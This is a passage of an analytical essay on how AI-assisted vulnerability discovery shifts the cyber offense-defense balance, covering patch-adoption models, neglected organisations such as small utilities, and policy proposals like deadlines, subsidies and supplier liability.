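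These exceptions cover much of an ordinary office, but leave gaps. A cloud provider patches its own software, but cannot tell whether a customer meant to give everyone access to a file. Automatic updates can also spread a mistake to millions of machines, as CrowdStrike's did. Most important for infrastructure, controllers and medical scanners rarely update themselves. AI-assisted discovery of flaws may quickly make a utility's billing office safer, while fixes for its plant equipment wait until the next shutdown.

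### When more searching favours defenders

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in a conflict. In its model of software flaws, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides have searched very little, they have mostly found different flaws, so an attacker can use nearly all the flaws they find. But an unchanging program has a finite number of flaws, so if both sides keep searching, defenders eventually find and remove almost all those an attacker could use.

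A simple calculation shows the pattern. Let a program have *N* flaws, and let each side independently find a share *p* of them. The expected number that attackers know and defenders have missed is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

This number rises until each side finds half the flaws, and then falls. But it assumes that users install every fix. If an operator installs only a share *i* of the fixes, the number of flaws it leaves open to attackers is

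*N* × *p* × (1 − *i* × *p*).

For a program with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Share each side finds | All fixes installed | 60% installed | 40% installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 30% | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| 70% | 21 | 41 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 | 58 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 | 60 |

An operator that installs every fix is much safer at the bottom of the table than in the middle. One that installs 60% gains almost nothing from the extra searching, and one that installs 40% is worse off with each row down the table. More searching starts to favour defenders once each side has found a share 1/(2*i*) of the flaws, where *i* is the share of fixes the operator installs. An operator that installs less than half of the fixes never reaches that point.

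Real organisations may be on either side of that threshold. In the data described earlier, they fully removed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, although they patched about 65% of affected machines within four weeks. The numbers would be worse if the calculation included the flaws that attackers first learn about from published patches and the new flaws that come with new versions of a program.

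Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, compared several possible improvements in technology and found that better vulnerability discovery could help attackers more than defenders, but faster patch adoption would help defenders a great deal. According to CSET, the Georgetown University centre where they did the work, the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities would fall by about 25% if users adopted patches five times as fast. CSET also says the number of computers still exposed after 100 days would fall by "400 percent". The number cannot fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means a drop to about a quarter or a fifth.

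The two researchers also modelled a world in which AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly. CSET reports that after 100 days, 30% more systems would be exposed than without those technologies. Attackers could use an exploit at once, but defenders would still have to install the patch. These figures come from a model built before today's AI agents, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its exact size.

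### Firms that were not worth attacking

Models of this kind assume that defenders respond when the danger grows, but Murphy and Stone think many never will. They distinguish leading companies such as Google, which invest heavily in security, from what they call *trailing-edge organisations*, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. Most of these have still avoided serious attacks. Murphy and Stone think this is because attacks needed skilled people for much of the work, there were too few such people, and the police caught some of them.

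AI weakens all three limits. An agent can do the work, people without training can direct it, and its attacks may contain fewer of the personal habits that investigators use to identify a culprit.

To see how this changes a criminal's decision, take a small utility that would pay a $200,000 ransom. If an expert has a 1 in 50 chance of success, an attempt is worth $4,000 on average. It is a waste of money if a week of the expert's time costs $5,000. An AI agent that costs $170 per attempt would be profitable even if it succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, because each attempt would be worth $200. The utility's defences are the same in both cases. (The ransom and the chances are invented, while $170 is close to the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs in Zero Energy.)

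Murphy and Stone argue that neglected firms will need to do more than match today's best defenders. AI lets attackers exploit a flaw sooner after it is announced, so a patching time that is excellent today may soon be too slow. While building a test for AI agents, one of the two exploited several serious flaws within hours, using only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published descriptions and the programs' change histories. Attackers can also use a repaired flaw to help find similar ones nearby and prepare several exploits, so that a single patch does not stop them.

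Waiting for a first attack before spending money is a poor plan, in their view, because security specialists will be scarce when everyone wants them at once. Improvements are also slow. Years before Equifax's 2017 breach, an audit found eight weaknesses in the company's patching and recommended automatic tools and a proper inventory. When a critical patch came out in March 2017, staff installed it within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice.

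The economic argument is strongest for attacks that an agent can carry out from start to finish. Criminals still have to negotiate with victims and move the money without getting caught, and AI does not make all of that easy. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, agrees that smaller companies become worth attacking, but doubts that every petty criminal will become an advanced hacker. He expects many to use ready-made AI services for familiar attacks. The attacks on American water utilities in July 2026 fit the prediction that small targets will no longer escape notice. But they are weak evidence that AI caused the change, because an exposed controller with a factory password was already easy to attack.

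### The optimistic reply

In the RUSI commentary *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, Aybars Tuncdogan expects AI to become an ordinary security tool after a dangerous period of adjustment. He compares it to Metasploit and other programs that automate parts of hacking, which caused similar alarm in the 2000s. Attackers did use them, but security teams adopted them too, and the alarm proved exaggerated. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* likewise predicts that AI will make code much safer in the long run, but that slow updates and old systems will leave people exposed for a while.

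Defenders have some natural advantages. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that they outnumber attackers and that an attacker must get through all the defences. But he also lists bureaucracy and the need for reliability among defenders' handicaps, and both are severe in infrastructure.

Murphy and Stone accept much of the optimistic case. They expect AI to reduce the number of flaws per line of new code and eventually to give defenders a decisive advantage in spotting intruders. They disagree with the optimists about how long poorly defended organisations will take to benefit, and how much damage those organisations will suffer first. The history of Metasploit does not settle this, because the "serious defenders" in Tuncdogan's account are those who adopted the tools.

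Several measurements could provide better evidence. If repeated AI searches of the same program find fewer serious flaws each time, even as programmers add new code, the supply of flaws is running out as the optimists expect. If small utilities and clinics start installing fixes before attackers exploit the flaws, the benefits are reaching the organisations that Murphy and Stone worry about. If small organisations make up a growing share of the victims of skilled attacks, that would support the pessimists. So far, the ledger shows many unconfirmed flaws and the patching data show organisations falling behind, so the pessimists' view of the near future is better supported.

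How long the basic measures must last therefore depends on the equipment. AI-assisted patching has begun to reach browsers, laptops and many cloud services. It will probably take a few years to reach firewalls and remote-access devices, because many organisations must first replace those that no longer receive updates. Controllers will take longest. If a plant buys one in 2027 and runs it for 20 years, the plant may have to keep it isolated until 2047.

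Attackers are unlikely to wait until operators have AI defences. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

### Proposals for closing the gap

Governments and companies could speed up different stages, and the best choice depends on which stage is slowest for the operator they want to protect.

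| Proposal | Stage it speeds up most | Main weakness for a small utility |
|---|---|---|
| Patching deadlines | Installing | Adds pressure but no staff |
| Subsidies | Installing, if they pay for labour and equipment | An audit alone repairs nothing |
| Shared services | Finding; installing, if crews are shared | Existing ones mostly find flaws |
| Supplier liability | Writing and releasing fixes | Slow to affect old equipment |
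| Early access to AI models | Finding | A utility rarely has its suppliers' code |

**Deadlines** work best for organisations that could patch faster but have not made it a priority. Murphy and Stone advise every organisation to measure how long critical patches take to reach all affected machines, and to set a target. Counting every machine matters because Equifax would have looked quick on a measure that missed one forgotten application. Koch wants company boards to follow these figures. Deadlines help less at a utility with one technician, which could measure its delays accurately and still miss the target every month.

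**Subsidies** could pay for that missing labour. Murphy and Stone suggest that governments pay for, or carry out, security audits of small organisations and support the training of specialists. An audit helps an operator that does not know its weaknesses, but the British departments described earlier show that organisations can agree to improvements and then not make them. Paying somebody to install patches and replace unsupported firewalls would do more for a utility that already has a long list of fixes to make.

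Shared services spread scarce expertise over many organisations, but they can easily shift work instead of reducing it. Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects sends enrolled projects reports that no human has reviewed, so maintainers must check them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) therefore recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, which excludes many of those most in need of help. A crew that installed updates for 20 neighbouring utilities would help with installation, which is slower than finding flaws, and could work during each plant's shutdown in turn.

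**Supplier liability** puts the cost on the companies that can repair a flaw once for all their customers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already goes in this direction by requiring makers of products with digital parts to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates throughout a stated support period. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027. Mayoral-Vilches objects that the Act checks a product mainly when it goes on sale, although AI might find a way to break into it the following week. He wants AI agents to check products continuously, which would suit his company's business. His criticism applies better to the one-off certificate than to the duty to keep supplying updates, which is what an operator needs most.

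Murphy and Stone propose a different kind of liability, under which people could sue a company that lost their data because it neglected reasonable security. This might persuade a large company to invest in security, but it would do little for a water plant. An attacker can stop the pumps without taking any data, and a town that paid damages would have less to spend on repairs.

Early access gives defenders time to find flaws before attackers have equally good models. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted only about 200 organisations. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic combined Glasswing with another access programme in October and created three levels of access. Giving access to the makers of controllers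 and medical devices is likely to do more good than giving it to each utility or hospital, because the makers have the source code and can issue a fix to every customer.

The head start may also be short. Aspen Digital describes work by the security engineer Niels Provos suggesting that well-designed supporting software can provide similar abilities without restricted models. Tuncdogan adds that a country whose defenders rely on a few foreign companies could lose access if prices, policies or export rules change. He recommends using the best commercial models for less sensitive work and locally run ones for secret code and infrastructure plans, even if these are somewhat weaker.
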